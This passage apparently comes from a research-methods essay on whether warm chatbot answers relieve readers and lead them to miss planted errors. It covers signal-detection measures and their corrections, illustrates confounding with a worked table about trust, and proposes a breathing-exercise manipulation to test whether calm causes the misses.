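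Training can improve discrimination without making people more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, but their criterion did not change significantly. The training included real photographs with flaws so that analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Lessons for chatbot users could include correct answers that sound odd, though spotting a fake image is very different from spotting a drug interaction.

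When each participant sees only one or two planted errors, many will catch all or none of them, and *z* is infinite at 100% and at 0%. A common correction adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of chances, so that two out of two becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. The same correction applies to false alarms. Pooling participants in a statistical model is usually better.

The sign of the criterion depends on what a study counts as a hit, so anyone comparing studies needs to check the definition. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Under that definition, the readers of neutral answers would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their d′ would still be 1.10, but their criterion would change from 0.29 to −0.29.

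### Whether relief causes the misses

Suppose the trial finds that warm answers lower anxiety, that readers of warm answers miss more errors, and that the most relieved readers miss the most. These results would not show that relief caused the misses, because the researchers randomly assigned the tone, not the relief. The correlation between relief and missed errors is therefore no better evidence of causation than one from a survey.

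Readers who are both vigilant and anxious may be anxious because they were vigilant, rather than the reverse. A reader who notices that an answer is wrong about paracetamol, for example, may stop believing what it says about her knee and start worrying again.

Something else could also cause both. Suppose 100 readers trust chatbots and 100 don't, and relief has no effect at all on whether they miss an error:

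| | Relieved | Miss the error, relieved or not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 trusting readers | 80 | 60% |
| 100 doubtful readers | 40 | 30% |

Of the 120 relieved readers, 60 miss the error (48 trusting and 12 doubtful), or 50%. Of the 80 who were not relieved, 30 miss it (12 trusting and 18 doubtful), or about 38%. Relief seems to increase misses by about 12 points, although it has no effect in this example. Adjusting for trust would correct the error here, but in a real study, tiredness, medical knowledge, reading speed and unmeasured causes could also distort the comparison.

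A better approach is to change anxiety by some means other than the answer. Before reading the answer, half of the participants in every group could do a short breathing exercise while the others spend the same time reading about something dull. If those who did the exercise are calmer and then miss more errors in the same answers, calm is the likely cause. If they are calmer and catch more errors, that would support the view that anxiety undermines people's confidence in their own judgement. Lowering anxiety is also easier to justify than frightening people who are already worried.

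The exercise also gives a rough idea of how much of warm wording's effect comes from calming users. Suppose the exercise lowers state anxiety by four points and raises the share of errors users miss by six percentage points, or 1.5 percentage points for each point of anxiety. If warm wording lowers anxiety by two points and raises the share of missed errors by ten percentage points, calm would account for about three of the ten. The other seven would have to come from something else, perhaps an impression that a kind chatbot is also competent.

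This calculation assumes that the exercise affects error detection only by calming people, and that each point of calm has the same effect whatever produced it. Both assumptions are doubtful, because slow breathing may also improve concentration, and calm from an exercise is not the same as relief at learning that a pain is probably harmless. In a second version, a nurse could truthfully tell half of the participants, before they read, that the screening call found nothing urgent. Their relief would then be about their own symptom, as it is with a chatbot. But the nurse's news also gives them a good reason to check the chatbot's answer about that symptom less carefully. It gives them no reason to trust the answer's information about paracetamol, so the researchers should focus on whether participants still notice an error there.
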